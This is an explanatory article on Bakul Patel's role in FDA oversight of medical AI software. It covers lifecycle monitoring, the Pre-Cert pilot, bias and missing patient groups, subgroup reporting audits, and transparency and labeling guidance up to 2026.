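# Bakul Patel on bias, transparency and real-world monitoring of medical AI

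## 2017 to 2020: the case for oversight after a device is approved

Bakul Patel is an engineer and former regulator who led digital health policy at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medical devices can be sold in the United States. He joined the FDA in 2008 and became associate director for digital health at its Center for Devices and Radiological Health. In September 2020 he became the first director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, and in 2022 he left for Google. As a regulator, he mainly argued that medical software, and AI software in particular, needs checking throughout its life, including after doctors and patients start using it.

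Patel's staff biography at Google Research, where he later worked, credits him with coining the term "software as a medical device" (SaMD), which means software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. An app that assesses photographs of moles is SaMD, but the code inside a pacemaker is not. The formal definition comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The biography also calls Patel the architect of two FDA projects, a pilot program for certifying software companies and a framework for AI devices that change after sale. The FDA published both under its own name, so their contents are the agency's proposals. Patel's own reasoning is easier to find in his slides and interviews.

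### How the FDA reviews a device

Premarket review is the FDA's check of a device before it may go on sale. In the most common form, 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device with no such equivalent can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

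*Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, an FDA discussion paper of April 2, 2019, describes several hypothetical devices, including an alarm for intensive care. The software reads a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm if it finds patterns that appear when a patient becomes unstable. If the algorithm is locked, the same readings always produce the same result. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after the hospital installs it, so readings that set off no alarm in January might set one off in June.

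The AI devices the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2019 typically had locked algorithms. Their makers could still retrain them and release new versions, but had to make another submission to the FDA if a change significantly affected performance or safety, altered the intended use, or was a major change to the algorithm. It was much less clear how that rule should apply to an algorithm that changed continuously.

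### Patel's reasons for continuous oversight

At a food and drug law conference on May 2, 2019, Patel explained why he thought the existing system suited software poorly. His slides, in Maloney, Patel and Pearson's *FDA's Software Precertification Program* (2019), compare hardware with software on three points. Hardware makers take months or years to develop a product and seldom modify it, while software developers take weeks to months and modify their products often. The FDA was receiving a stable volume of about 3,500 510(k) submissions, and Patel saw the potential for an "exponential increase" if every digital product and update were submitted too. Regulators had little information about how older devices performed in use, but digital products could supply a great deal of it.

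The slides contain no figures for software, and the growth in submissions was a forecast. The claim about data matters most, because the rest of Patel's case depends on it, but it needs a qualification. Evidence of a device's accuracy is often harder to collect than data on its use. A connected alarm can easily record every time it sounds, but somebody has to establish whether the patient was really becoming unstable and enter that in a form the maker can use.

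Patel made the same comparison in *Digital Health*, an undated set of slides for the University of California, San Francisco. The slides date from late 2020 or after, since they give his title as director of the new Center and mention an FDA update of September 2020. He called for a move from "episodic oversight" to "continuous oversight", which would rest on trust in the company and "a pragmatic check-in with real-world performance data". A diagram shows a cycle in which a company selects data, trains a model, validates it, puts it into use and monitors it, then uses the new data for the next round of training. The FDA carries out checks at several points in the cycle.

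In the same slides, Patel also wrote that the FDA's method of reviewing one product at a time was "blind to presence of other products in the real world". For example, two alarms that the FDA cleared separately may end up in the same ward, though no reviewer considered how staff would cope with both.

### The April 2019 proposal, step by step

The discussion paper was the FDA's first detailed attempt to apply this thinking to AI. It proposed what the agency called a total product lifecycle approach, with oversight of a device's development, premarket review, later changes and performance in use. The FDA warned that the full approach might need new legislation. The paper was not yet draft guidance, but Patel told Medtech Insight, in *If You Build It, They Will Come*, that he expected it to lead to draft guidance.

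First, an AI developer would follow "good machine learning practices" in addition to the quality system that the FDA expects of every device maker. Its data should be relevant to the clinical problem and suit the device's intended use, and it should keep training data separate from test data. If the intensive care alarm were tested on the same patients it was trained on, a good score might mostly reflect memorization.

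Premarket review comes next. The maker submits evidence on the first version of the alarm and can add a plan for future versions, in two parts:

- **SaMD Pre-Specifications** state what the maker intends to change. For the alarm, the maker wants fewer false alarms with no loss of sensitivity (the share of unstable patients whom the alarm correctly flags). It also wants consistent performance across groups of patients, especially where monitoring suggests that the alarm does worse.
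- **The Algorithm Change Protocol** sets out how the maker will do this safely: where new data will come from, when retraining will happen, which tests and targets a new version must pass, and how users will hear about it.

Together they form what the FDA called a "predetermined change control plan", an idea that remained in use after the paper. By accepting the plan, the agency would authorize changes the maker had not yet made.

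Suppose the alarm is now in use and the maker wants to reduce false alarms. It collects patient data as the protocol prescribes, retrains the algorithm and tests the new version on separate data. The new version produces fewer false alarms and is just as sensitive. The maker updates the labeling (the information that comes with the device, including its test results), notifies the hospitals, records the change in its files and releases the new version without another FDA review.

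The FDA also described an update that would fall outside the plan. In this example, retraining does not change the alarm's sensitivity or its rate of false alarms, but the alarm can now perform equally well 15 minutes before the patient becomes unstable. Doctors might value this more than a modest fall in false alarms. But the alarm would now be predicting instability instead of detecting it, and the protocol contains no method for testing predictions. The plan covers only changes that the maker foresaw and said how it would test, so the FDA could review a new plan before the maker released this update.

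Some changes of use could fit within a plan. In another of the FDA's examples, software checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspect images up the radiologist's queue. With a suitable plan, the maker could let the software alert nurses too, once it reached a preset level of accuracy. Training it to find pneumonia would probably need a new submission.

The last step is monitoring in actual use. Makers would commit to tracking performance, tell users about changes, and send the FDA periodic reports on updates and results. The paper gives less detail on this step than on any other. The FDA listed several possible reporting channels, such as annual reports, suggested that the frequency of reporting could depend on the device's risk, and asked the public what other mechanisms might be necessary. Patel later put the number of comments on the paper at 979, and his summary of them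 includes a request to outline what a real-world performance plan would look like. The lack of an outline was a serious gap because continuous oversight depends on that plan more than on any other document.

In a letter of June 3, 2019, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for specialists in health data, supported the framework but raised a different objection, that the FDA had assumed periodic, deliberate updates with time to test each one. Its members reported that many products would adapt constantly to incoming data. The FDA's own examples support AMIA's reading of the framework. In one, an app that analyzes skin lesions learns from real-world data, but the maker releases the learning version only after it has passed its tests. That is closer to a locked algorithm with regular updates than to one that keeps learning while in clinical use.

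AMIA wanted evaluations at set intervals, whether or not the maker had planned an update. It also proposed comparing an adaptive algorithm with a fixed earlier version, with an FDA review whenever the two diverged too much. It wanted another review if the software began learning from a population unlike the one it had trained on. AMIA also asked for guidance on testing for bias, a subject that an FDA advisory committee took up in October 2020. AMIA accepted Patel's premise and did not argue for keeping the old system, but it asked for firmer checks after sale.

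### Pre-Cert: certifying the company first

The FDA's lifecycle approach was older than the AI paper. It came from the Software Precertification Program (Pre-Cert), a pilot that the FDA announced in July 2017 and developed with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson and Roche. Pre-Cert would have examined the company first, rather than the product as in traditional review. A company that passed could then have sold some products with a shorter review or none.

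Under the FDA's January 2019 working model, *Software Precertification Program*, appraisers would spend two to five days studying how a company developed, tested and maintained its software. They would look for excellence in five areas: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture" of watching for problems. A company with a limited track record could reach Level 1 and sell certain lower-risk software without review. Level 2, for companies with a proven record, would also cover some moderate-risk software.

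Riskier products would get a streamlined review. The FDA would still examine the clinical algorithm, the test results, the hazards and the labeling, but would skip documents about the development process that the appraisal had already covered. Minor changes, even to software that diagnosed or treated critical conditions, would need no review.

In return, companies would monitor their products after launch and give the FDA access to the results. Brad Thompson, a lawyer for a coalition of software developers, said in Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program* that industry wanted faster approvals and the FDA wanted more control, so the agency was offering to trade one for the other.

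The arrangement's value to patients depended on the quality of the evidence gathered after sale, and the FDA's own examples give some reason for doubt. One concerns software that helps radiologists find disease on scans. The maker counts a false positive whenever the software reports disease and the radiologist disagrees, then investigates if the trend worsens. This would catch some software faults, but radiologists can be wrong too, and the measure would not detect disease that both had missed.

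Another illustration shows how a company might prove that it learns from real-world data. The main indicators are how long the company takes to bring changes to market and the ratio of positive to negative sentiment about new features. The FDA noted that these suited the company's business objective of wider adoption, but they are little help in judging whether patients got the right diagnosis. The agency also planned to rely on trends and summaries rather than raw data, and did not intend to publish individual companies' performance reports.

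### The objection that Pre-Cert weakened protection

In a 2018 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Theodore Lee of Yale and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard suggested that Pre-Cert could lead to less rigorous oversight and weaker studies of safety and effectiveness, according to Healio's *Experts express concerns about FDA precertification program for health apps* (2018). GE Healthcare also objected that an earlier draft opened the higher level of certification to companies that had never made a medical device, which it called an "unnecessary risk", as Mulero reported in *CDRH Faces Tight Deadline as Questions Raised on Pre-Cert Pilot Design* (2018).

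The January 2019 model partly addressed GE's complaint by reserving Level 2 for companies with a proven record of delivering products. Newcomers could still earn Level 1, which allowed them to sell some low-risk software without review.

In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Patty Murray, Elizabeth Warren and Tina Smith, wrote to the heads of the FDA and its device center. They argued that the FDA should make sure it had the means to guarantee safe software and hold companies to account. Pre-Cert instead relied heavily on development standards and data collected after sale to shorten or remove premarket review. The senators also questioned the use of outside appraisers and asked which laws allowed the pilot.

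MedTech Dive quoted Thompson's view that there was "simply no legal authority" to take such software out of the standard 510(k) process. Patel had said at a conference in late September 2018 that the FDA would run the pilot under its existing powers, and a spokesperson told MedTech Dive much the same after the senators' letter. The two positions are compatible, because a pilot might fit within existing law even if a permanent program did not. The FDA conceded in the working model that full implementation might require new authority.

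On safety, the FDA replied that products from certified companies would have to meet the same legal standards as any others. Pre-Cert would only change when and how the agency gathered evidence. To test this, it planned to put earlier submissions through the new process and volunteers' new products through both systems. One team would do a traditional review, another would rely on the company appraisal and the streamlined file, and the FDA would compare their findings.

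This was a sensible test of the streamlined review, but it was less suited to products that would skip review altogether. The FDA would confirm the risk category of those products and publish descriptions of them without assessing the clinical evidence before sale. Patients would depend on the company's own standards and on monitoring that might detect a fault only after it had affected someone.

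The FDA sent the senators a detailed response in June 2019. On October 30, they wrote again to say that they still doubted the program's legality and its ability to protect the public, according to an announcement from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight* (2019).

The dispute also affected the AI proposal. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that critics including the American Medical Association and Microsoft complained that the proposal relied on ideas that were untested or still under development. Some commenters also questioned its ties to Pre-Cert. Patel's San Francisco slides still listed the date for turning the pilot into a permanent program as "TBD". The FDA ended the pilot in 2022.

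## 2020 and early 2021: bias and missing patient groups

In its 2019 letter, AMIA had asked the FDA for guidance on testing AI devices for bias. The agency raised the subject with its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee at a day-long online meeting on October 22, 2020. The committee gives the FDA non-binding advice on complex questions about medical devices and their use by patients. The meeting notice, the FDA's *October 22, 2020* (2020), listed three topics: the makeup of the datasets used to train AI software, the information patients receive about a device, and what affects their trust in it. In slides on the committee's recommendations, Gray, Chittooran and Khatri (2020) described the first topic as also covering the data used to validate the software.

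Patel spoke at the meeting, which the FDA webcast, and two trade publications quoted his talk.

### Patel's warning about data

Here, a device is biased if it is systematically less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Miliard reports in *FDA leader talks evolving strategy for AI and machine learning validation* that Patel said data constraints of location, quantity and cleanliness "might drive inherent bias". Patel did not want the FDA to find out only after a product reached the market that it was "missing a certain type of population, or demographic".

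Patel gave no examples in the published remarks, but the FDA's background paper, *Executive Summary for the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020), contains several. Algorithms for classifying skin lesions performed about as well as dermatologists on patients with light skin but worse on patients with darker skin. The FDA also noted that hospitals may keep poor or incomplete digital records on some of the most vulnerable groups, which leaves algorithms fewer usable cases to learn from.

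At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorized only locked algorithms, so a gap in the training data would stay in the device until its maker retrained the algorithm.

Patel also called it "fundamental" to separate training, validation and test data. Developers fit an algorithm to the training data, compare different versions on the validation data, and measure the chosen version on the test data. (Regulators also use "validation" for the final check.) Testing on the training patients rewards memorization, and reporting the winning version's score on the validation data can overstate its accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an algorithm on the same 100 patients, and each version is really 80% accurate. The best could easily score 87% by luck, but it would score around 80% on new patients.

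Separating the data sets does not remove bias, however. If all three sets come from one hospital, they probably lack the same groups of patients, and the test will not reveal the problem. External validation, which means testing on data from institutions that supplied none of the training data, can reveal it. The FDA cited a review of 516 published studies of AI for interpreting medical images, only 6% of which had used external validation.

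Bias can also come from sources other than missing patient groups. The FDA described pneumonia software that learns to recognize portable X-ray machines. Hospitals use these machines for very ill patients, who often have pneumonia, so the software can score well without identifying the disease. At a hospital that uses portable machines more widely, it would raise many false alarms.

An algorithm trained on old records can also repeat unequal treatment. Suppose doctors used to refer too few women for heart tests, and a developer trains an algorithm on their records to predict referrals. The algorithm will recommend too few tests for women even if half the patients in the dataset are women. If the developer tests it on data from the same records, those recommendations would be scored as correct, so comparing accuracy by sex might not reveal the problem.

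### What Cornelison and Baird added

Other speakers were more explicit than Patel about demographic groups. Terri Cornelison, chief medical officer and director for the health of women at the FDA's device center, said that most algorithm designs ignored the effects of sex, gender, age, race and ethnicity on health. She warned patients that an algorithm "may not represent you if the data do not include you", as MedTech Dive reported. According to Jercich's *FDA highlights the need to address bias in AI*, Cornelison also said that a clinical study may hide different results for men and women if it does not identify patients' sex.

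Pat Baird, head of global software standards at the device maker Philips, was more concerned with where hospitals would use a device. He said an algorithm that had learned the health needs of teenagers in Maine would not work well in a Florida retirement community. He called this kind of bias unintentional and hard to identify, and proposed a public classification of its types.

Monica Parker, a committee member from Emory University, asked whether developers were testing their devices mainly at academic and technology centers on the coasts. She preferred data from the hospitals and clinicians who serve the patients a device is for. Parker also reminded the committee that people within one demographic group differ, so even a separate result for Black patients, for example, could hide a problem among older Black women.

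### How an average hides a weak result

Patel's worry about a missing group is hard to settle from a single accuracy figure. In an invented example, a maker tests its software on 1,000 patients who all have a disease, most of whom belong to group A.

| | Patients with the disease | Correctly flagged | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 828 | 72 | 92% |
| Group B | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
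| Everyone | 1,000 | 898 | 102 | 89.8% |

The overall sensitivity of 89.8% is close to group A's because nine-tenths of the patients are in group A. Group B has a tenth of the patients but 29% of the missed cases. In a hospital with equal numbers of patients with the disease from each group, the same software would have a sensitivity of 81%.

Reporting the groups separately solves this only if each group is large enough. Suppose the maker had tested 20 patients from group B and the software had flagged 14 of them. The sensitivity would again be 70%, but the margin of error would now be 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 20 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 50% to 90%. The software might therefore work almost as well for group B as for group A, or it might miss half the cases in group B.

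With 100 patients, the interval narrows to between 61% and 79%. To reduce the margin to five points, the maker would need about 320 group B patients with the disease. If one in 20 of the people it tests has the disease, it would have to test about 6,400 people from group B.

Representative data can include too few patients from a small group to show how a device works for them. If a group makes up 2% of the national population, a dataset of 1,000 patients that matches the population contains only 20 of its members. To find out how well the device works for them, the maker has to recruit more than their share of the population.

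### Finding bias after sale

On March 3, 2021, Patel gave an interview for the *Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons*. *The digital transformation in health care*, by Mujumdar and Jeffcoat, contains answers based on the interview but is not a transcript, so the exact wording may not be Patel's. According to these answers, bias in AI is "impossible to completely avoid" and can have racial, gender, age or socioeconomic effects. One way to address it is for the FDA and manufacturers to look for bias in real-world data, then correct the algorithm or identify needed changes to its training data.

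In October 2020, Patel had warned against discovering only after a product was on sale that its data lacked a patient group. The two statements are compatible if premarket testing and later monitoring are used to find different failures. A maker can count the patients in its dataset before it sells anything. If the dataset has no children, or only 20 people from group B, the FDA can ask for more evidence or a narrower intended use without waiting for real-world data.

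Other failures may appear only in use, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner, its mix of patients changes, or doctors trust an alert for one kind of patient and dismiss it for another. Monitoring can also pool rare cases from many hospitals until there are enough to measure, whereas a premarket study may have too few.

The interview partly supports this reading. Patel also said that training data should be diverse and representative of the device's uses, and that makers should retrain on up-to-date data. But in the same answer he called AI devices "ideal" for Pre-Cert, which would have let some products skip premarket review. For those products, the FDA's first chance to notice a missing patient group would have been during monitoring, which is the outcome Patel had warned against.

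The delay could affect many people. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Review Can Limit Bias Risks in Medical Devices Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) pointed out that hospital software often runs automatically in the background for all patients, whereas a surgeon chooses a hip implant for one patient at a time. Pew wanted the FDA to routinely analyze manufacturers' data by sex, age, race and ethnicity during premarket review.

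To monitor the software, a hospital also needs records of who actually had the disease and which patients belong to group B. If it follows up only the patients the software flags, it will not find the cases the software missed, and poor sensitivity may look fine.

Patel discussed equity and access again in May 2021 in *The FDA's Bakul Patel on Regulating AI Medical Devices*, an AI Health Podcast interview with Rajpurkar, Saporta and colleagues (2021).

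### Bias as a deliberate adjustment

Patel's San Francisco slides list "identifying and removing bias" among the challenges for AI devices. On the next slide, a set of open questions, he wrote that hidden bias can harm decisions but "transparent bias" can improve personalized medicine. His example was a model trained on a national population and then tuned to local conditions. He thought the local version might also offer lessons for the national one.

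Patel used "bias" in a different sense here. A locally tuned model is biased in that it favors the patterns of one place, which may be what the patients there need. Baird's retirement community would be better off with software adjusted for older people, as long as doctors knew about the adjustment and did not use the software on teenagers.

Openness does not guarantee fair tuning, though. If a hospital's patients are nearly all from group A, an adjustment that raises average accuracy could make the software worse for the few from group B. The hospital could instead lower the threshold at which the software flags group B patients. That would catch more cases but also send more healthy people for unnecessary tests.

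If 50 hospitals each tune the same product, there will be 50 versions in use, and the maker's original test results will not apply exactly to any of them. Each hospital would need enough local patients to check its own version, and small hospitals are the least likely to have enough. Patel presented such tuning as a research question, and the slides do not cover how the FDA would oversee it.

### How often makers publish results by group

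Several audits have since examined how much evidence on patient groups is public for FDA-authorized devices. The health news site STAT published an early one in February 2021, covering 161 AI products authorized between 2012 and 2020. According to the summary in *Medical AI's Hidden Data*, the makers of only 73 products disclosed how many patients were in the test data, and the numbers ranged from under 100 to more than 15,000. Makers broke down the study population by gender for 13 products and by race for seven.

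These figures count descriptions of who was in a study, a lower standard than reporting how well the device worked for each group. Some companies told STAT they had tested their products on large, diverse populations but had not made the results public. An FDA official responded that a new action plan aimed to make manufacturers evaluate their products more rigorously, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Approved Many Medical Devices Without Making Clinical Data Public*.

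A larger audit examined the FDA's public decision summaries for 691 AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. The summaries for 660 devices (95.5%) gave no demographic information about study participants. Only 60 devices (8.7%) had results for separate groups: 49 by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, and one by skin tone.

Reporting improved, but most newer devices still had no subgroup results in their summaries. The share with such results rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for those cleared from 2021 on. The increase came after the October 2020 meeting, but the audit was not designed to explain it.

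The studies were often small as well, with a median sample size of 300 among the 323 devices whose summaries gave one. A group that makes up 10% of such a study has 30 members, and perhaps only a few of them have the disease. Even if the maker publishes a separate result for that group, it may be too imprecise to show whether the device works for them.

The most recent audit covers 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and searched for matching publications. They linked only 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. They call these trials prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting data, but their own breakdown classes four of the 34 as retrospective.

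Nine of the 34 trials reported an analysis by subgroup. Five analysed results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. Many trials also left out people who might later encounter the device. Nearly all excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials and one of the three radiology trials excluded pregnant women. Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that excluded patients "still show up in your emergency department".

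Makers may have tested more than nine of the 1,357 devices on separate groups. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials, and a maker can analyze subgroups in old patient records without registering anything. That helps explain why the audit of FDA summaries for 691 devices, about half as many, found 60 with subgroup results. The summaries are also shorter than the files makers submit.

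A missing result can therefore mean that the maker never recorded patients' race or age, that it recorded them but did not compare the groups, or that it made the comparison and showed the FDA but not the public. Only in the last case could the agency have acted on a problem before the device was sold. The audits cannot show which explanation is correct, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was deficient. In all three cases, a doctor choosing a device cannot check how well it works for a particular group.

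Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require testing on diverse datasets, with demographic reporting, before it clears a device. This requirement is close to what Patel asked for in 2020. Makers would also run prospective studies with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and trials at several centers with at least 2,000 patients afterward. These studies would still give imprecise results for small groups. In a study of 500, a group that makes up 10% of patients has 50 members. Even if all 50 had the disease, a measured sensitivity of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. In a trial of 2,000, the margin would fall to about six points, but the device would already be on sale.

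## October 2021: what users of medical AI should be told

In January 2021 the FDA published its first action plan for AI-based medical software, in response to comments on the 2019 discussion paper. The agency planned to issue draft guidance on predetermined change control plans, support good machine learning practices, make devices more transparent to users, develop ways to evaluate and improve algorithms, and pilot real-world performance monitoring. In the FDA's announcement, Patel called the plan "a holistic approach based on total product lifecycle oversight" and expected it to evolve.

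Patel discussed transparency, which his statement had not mentioned, at an online public workshop on October 14, 2021. According to the FDA's invitation, *Transparency of AI/ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2021), the agency wanted advice on what makers should put in the labeling and public information for AI devices.

### Patel's remarks at the workshop

Patel said the safety and effectiveness of AI devices were "still unclear to patients and providers", MedTech Dive reported. He asked for "appropriately tailored oversight" to ensure that the benefits outweighed the risks, taking into account usability, trust, equity and accountability. To achieve transparency, he concluded, "we must first understand" what it means to users and what makes them trust the technology.

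Patel could have meant two different problems by "unclear." A maker may have good evidence that never reaches the doctor, in which case publishing it would help. Or the evidence may not exist, in which case changing the label would not provide it. It is not clear from Patel's published remarks which he meant, and the audits of missing data cannot be used to tell the two problems apart.

Consulting users first was reasonable, although the FDA had asked its patient committee about information and trust a year earlier. The agency did not publish its draft guidance on labeling AI devices until January 2025.

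### Disclosure, explanation and notice

The FDA offered the workshop a working definition of transparency as how clearly users and others learn what they need to know about a device: what it is for, how the maker developed it, how well it works and, where possible, how it reaches its results. According to FDA staff Shick, Webber and colleagues in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), participants generally accepted this definition. They also asked to be told about changes and faults once a device was in use. People at the workshop were therefore using "transparency" to mean at least three things: disclosure of data and test results, an explanation of how the software reached a result, and notice of later changes.

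With disclosure, a hospital using the intensive care alarm in the FDA's 2019 paper would know which patients the maker had tested it on and how many unstable patients it missed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* gives a real example of why this matters, a Mayo Clinic tool for predicting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The tool was highly accurate in the clinic's general population but only slightly better than chance in some higher-risk patients, such as people who had just had a certain type of heart surgery. Labeling suits this kind of information because a locked algorithm's test results stay the same until the maker releases a new version. Patel's remark that safety and effectiveness were unclear is above all an argument for disclosure.

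An explanation would tell a nurse why the alarm had sounded, perhaps because the patient's blood oxygen was falling while the heart rate rose. The maker writes the labeling before that patient arrives, so it can describe only the inputs and the general method, and the reasons for a particular alarm have to appear on the screen. Pew argued that knowing a tool's logic helps users find flaws such as a reliance on the type of X-ray machine. But a convincing explanation can be wrong, and a nurse who believes it may trust a false alarm more. In his reported remarks at the workshop, Patel did not ask for explanations of individual results.

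The maker would notify the hospital when it updates the alarm, or when the alarm begins to miss patients on one brand of monitor. A label can carry a version number and an address for updates, but the maker still has to tell users about changes and problems. Shick and colleagues report that doctors and other providers wanted to hear about modifications, malfunctions and changes in performance, and wanted a reliable way to report faults to makers. Patients suggested a standard entry in their electronic health records whenever an AI device played a part in their care. This would make it easier for a hospital to warn patients about a recall, because it would have a record of whose scans the software read.

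Patel's reported workshop remarks do not mention notice, but it was part of the lifecycle approach he had promoted since 2019.

### How much information is enough

Jack Resneck, then president-elect of the American Medical Association, wanted the FDA to focus on patient outcomes and on clinical validation in peer-reviewed publications. He said doctors could not reassure their patients if a developer's approach was "just trust us". *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) cites a review that supports his complaint. Of 100 AI products approved for sale in Europe, only 36 had peer-reviewed evidence of their performance, and only 18 of those showed even potential clinical impact.

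Pat Baird of Philips, who had also spoken at the 2020 meeting, said the general principles of labeling "have been around for decades". Makers wanted to know what else patients and caregivers needed. He said labeling should be "helpful and not overwhelming".

Resneck asked that evidence exist and be public, while Baird worried about how much of it to put in front of a patient. The two positions can be reconciled, because a maker can publish a full study and still give the patient a single page.

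Commercial secrecy was harder to resolve. Industry participants said their manuals, training and feedback systems already told users enough, and they wanted any new demands to depend on a device's risk and to protect proprietary information. But some patients and providers wanted insight into the source code and any changes to it, according to the lawyer Hanson (2021), in *FDA Convenes Medical Device Workshop Focused on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Another law firm's summary, Mintz's *Coverage of FDA’s AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop*, suggests that most participants cared more about how a maker had trained an algorithm and how accurate it was for particular patients. That request is more useful, because a doctor could read all of the alarm's code without learning how many patients it misses.

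According to *ACR Urges AI Transparency During FDA Workshop* (2021), Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology asked for information that a radiologist could act on: which patient groups were in the training data, how the maker had validated the model, and whether it would work with the hospital's own scanners and patients. Yet some providers told the FDA that they wanted to trust a device at face value, without an in-depth review of whether it would work for their patients. They also wanted standard tests before the agency authorized a device. More thorough premarket review may help a busy doctor more than a longer label.

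Jeff Shuren, who directed the FDA device center that included Patel's Center of Excellence, called it "essential" that training data represent the intended patients by age, gender, sex, race and ethnicity. Patel mentioned equity but did not set out such a requirement in his reported remarks. Shuren's demand goes further than transparency, because a device may still fail older women even if its maker discloses that its data included none.

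### A label in layers

Patients at the workshop liked the idea of a short overview, like the nutrition label on food, backed by a longer document, like the insert that comes with prescription medicine. Participants also discussed separate versions for patients and providers. Pew credits the nutrition-label approach to researchers at Duke University and the Mayo Clinic.

A short version for clinic staff might look like this for an invented product that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

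| Item | Information |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Uses AI to find eye disease that needs a specialist, in adults with diabetes. A doctor reviews every result. |
| Tested on | 2,000 adults at eight clinics, of whom 400 had the disease |
| Missed cases | 10 of every 100 people with the disease (range 7 to 13) |
| False alarms | 10 of every 100 people without the disease (range 9 to 11) |
| Weakest group result | Black patients: 20 missed of every 100 with the disease (range 8 to 32). Only 40 such patients in the test. |
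| Not tested on | Children or pregnant women |
| Equipment | Only the cameras listed in the full document |
| Version | 2.1, locked. All results above are for this version. |
| Changes and faults | The maker emails registered clinics. Report faults through the help menu. |

The full document would give results by age, sex, race and camera, explain how specialists decided who had the disease, and cite the published study. The software could warn staff if they entered a child's date of birth. A patient might receive only a few sentences, saying that a computer program checked their photographs, that it misses about one in ten people who have the disease, and that they should come back if their sight changes.

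Accurate figures can still mislead a clinic if the disease is more or less common there than among the people tested. In the test, the software flagged 360 people with the disease and 160 without it, so 69% of those it flagged were ill. At a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, the software would correctly flag 45 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 95, so only 32% of the flagged patients would be ill. The rates of missed cases and false alarms are the same, but a doctor at this clinic should be much less confident in a positive result. The full document could include a table for clinics with different rates of disease.

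Layering the information largely deals with Baird's concern about overload. It would satisfy Resneck only if the bottom layer contained a sound published study. The maker also decides what goes in the top layer, and could put the overall miss rate there while leaving the result for Black patients in a lower layer. A rule that the short label must include the result for the group with the worst performance, with its range, would prevent this.

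A clinic that reads the sample label could send its Black patients straight to a specialist. That would protect them, but they would get little benefit from the software until its maker improved it or collected better evidence.

### The 2024 principles and the 2025 draft guidance

Patel left the FDA in 2022, so the later documents are not his. In 2024 the agency published transparency principles for machine learning devices with Health Canada and the British medicines and devices regulator, according to a timeline in *Safety and Efficacy Perspectives in Clinical AI* by Nundy (2025), an FDA adviser. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), a draft guidance issued that January, lists the principles and the 2021 workshop among the agency's continuing efforts.

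Many of the draft's labeling recommendations concern disclosure of the sources, size and demographics of the development data, the sites and design of the validation study, and accuracy figures with confidence intervals. The FDA recommends separate results for important subgroups, generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and by site and equipment. Makers should also state known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. For example, when the software suggests a rare form of a disease, a doctor would want to know if the training data included only a few patients with it.

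The FDA asks makers to state what an output means and to describe at a high level how they built the model. It sees some value in displays that explain a result but warns that they could "significantly mislead users" if makers do not design and test them well. The public summary of a device should describe how the maker will update the model, and the maker's monitoring plan should cover how it will tell users about the results.

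The FDA suggests, but does not require, a model card. This is a short summary of a model's characteristics, performance and limits, and it resembles the top layer of the sample label. The FDA also cautions that telling users about a significant risk, such as poor performance in a subgroup, may not be enough to control that risk.

Patients may still see little of this information. The FDA counts patients as users if they operate the device, interpret its results or make decisions based on those results. An unconscious patient in intensive care does none of these, although the alarm may affect that patient more than anyone else.

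Two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, objected that the draft was written for complex AI devices and neglected simpler ones, and they wanted a more tailored approach, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA’s guidance*. A tool that only measures the width of a bone probably does not need the same label as one that diagnoses cancer. But simple software can also work less well for some patients, so its simplicity does not by itself justify leaving out subgroup results.

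### Which parts are binding

The draft's recommendations are not binding, and would not become so in a final version. In the FDA's guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something. The draft also refers to existing laws and regulations, which apply whatever happens to it:

- Labeling must contain adequate directions for use, and makers must include the proposed labeling when they apply to sell a device.
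- Devices covered by the FDA's identification rules need a unique identifier, and a new version needs a new one.
- Most authorizations require a public summary. Makers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
- Makers must report certain injuries, malfunctions, corrections and recalls to the FDA.

The FDA says that giving clear information about a model and its performance is one way to meet the rule on directions for use. No general rule cited in the draft requires a maker to print accuracy by race. But the agency can ask for more information when it reviews a device, and some types of device have their own binding labeling requirements.

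The agency has been slow to finish the guidance, and the labeling advice was still a draft in October 2026, five years after the workshop. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. On October 1, 2026, it moved the guidance to its top priorities for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

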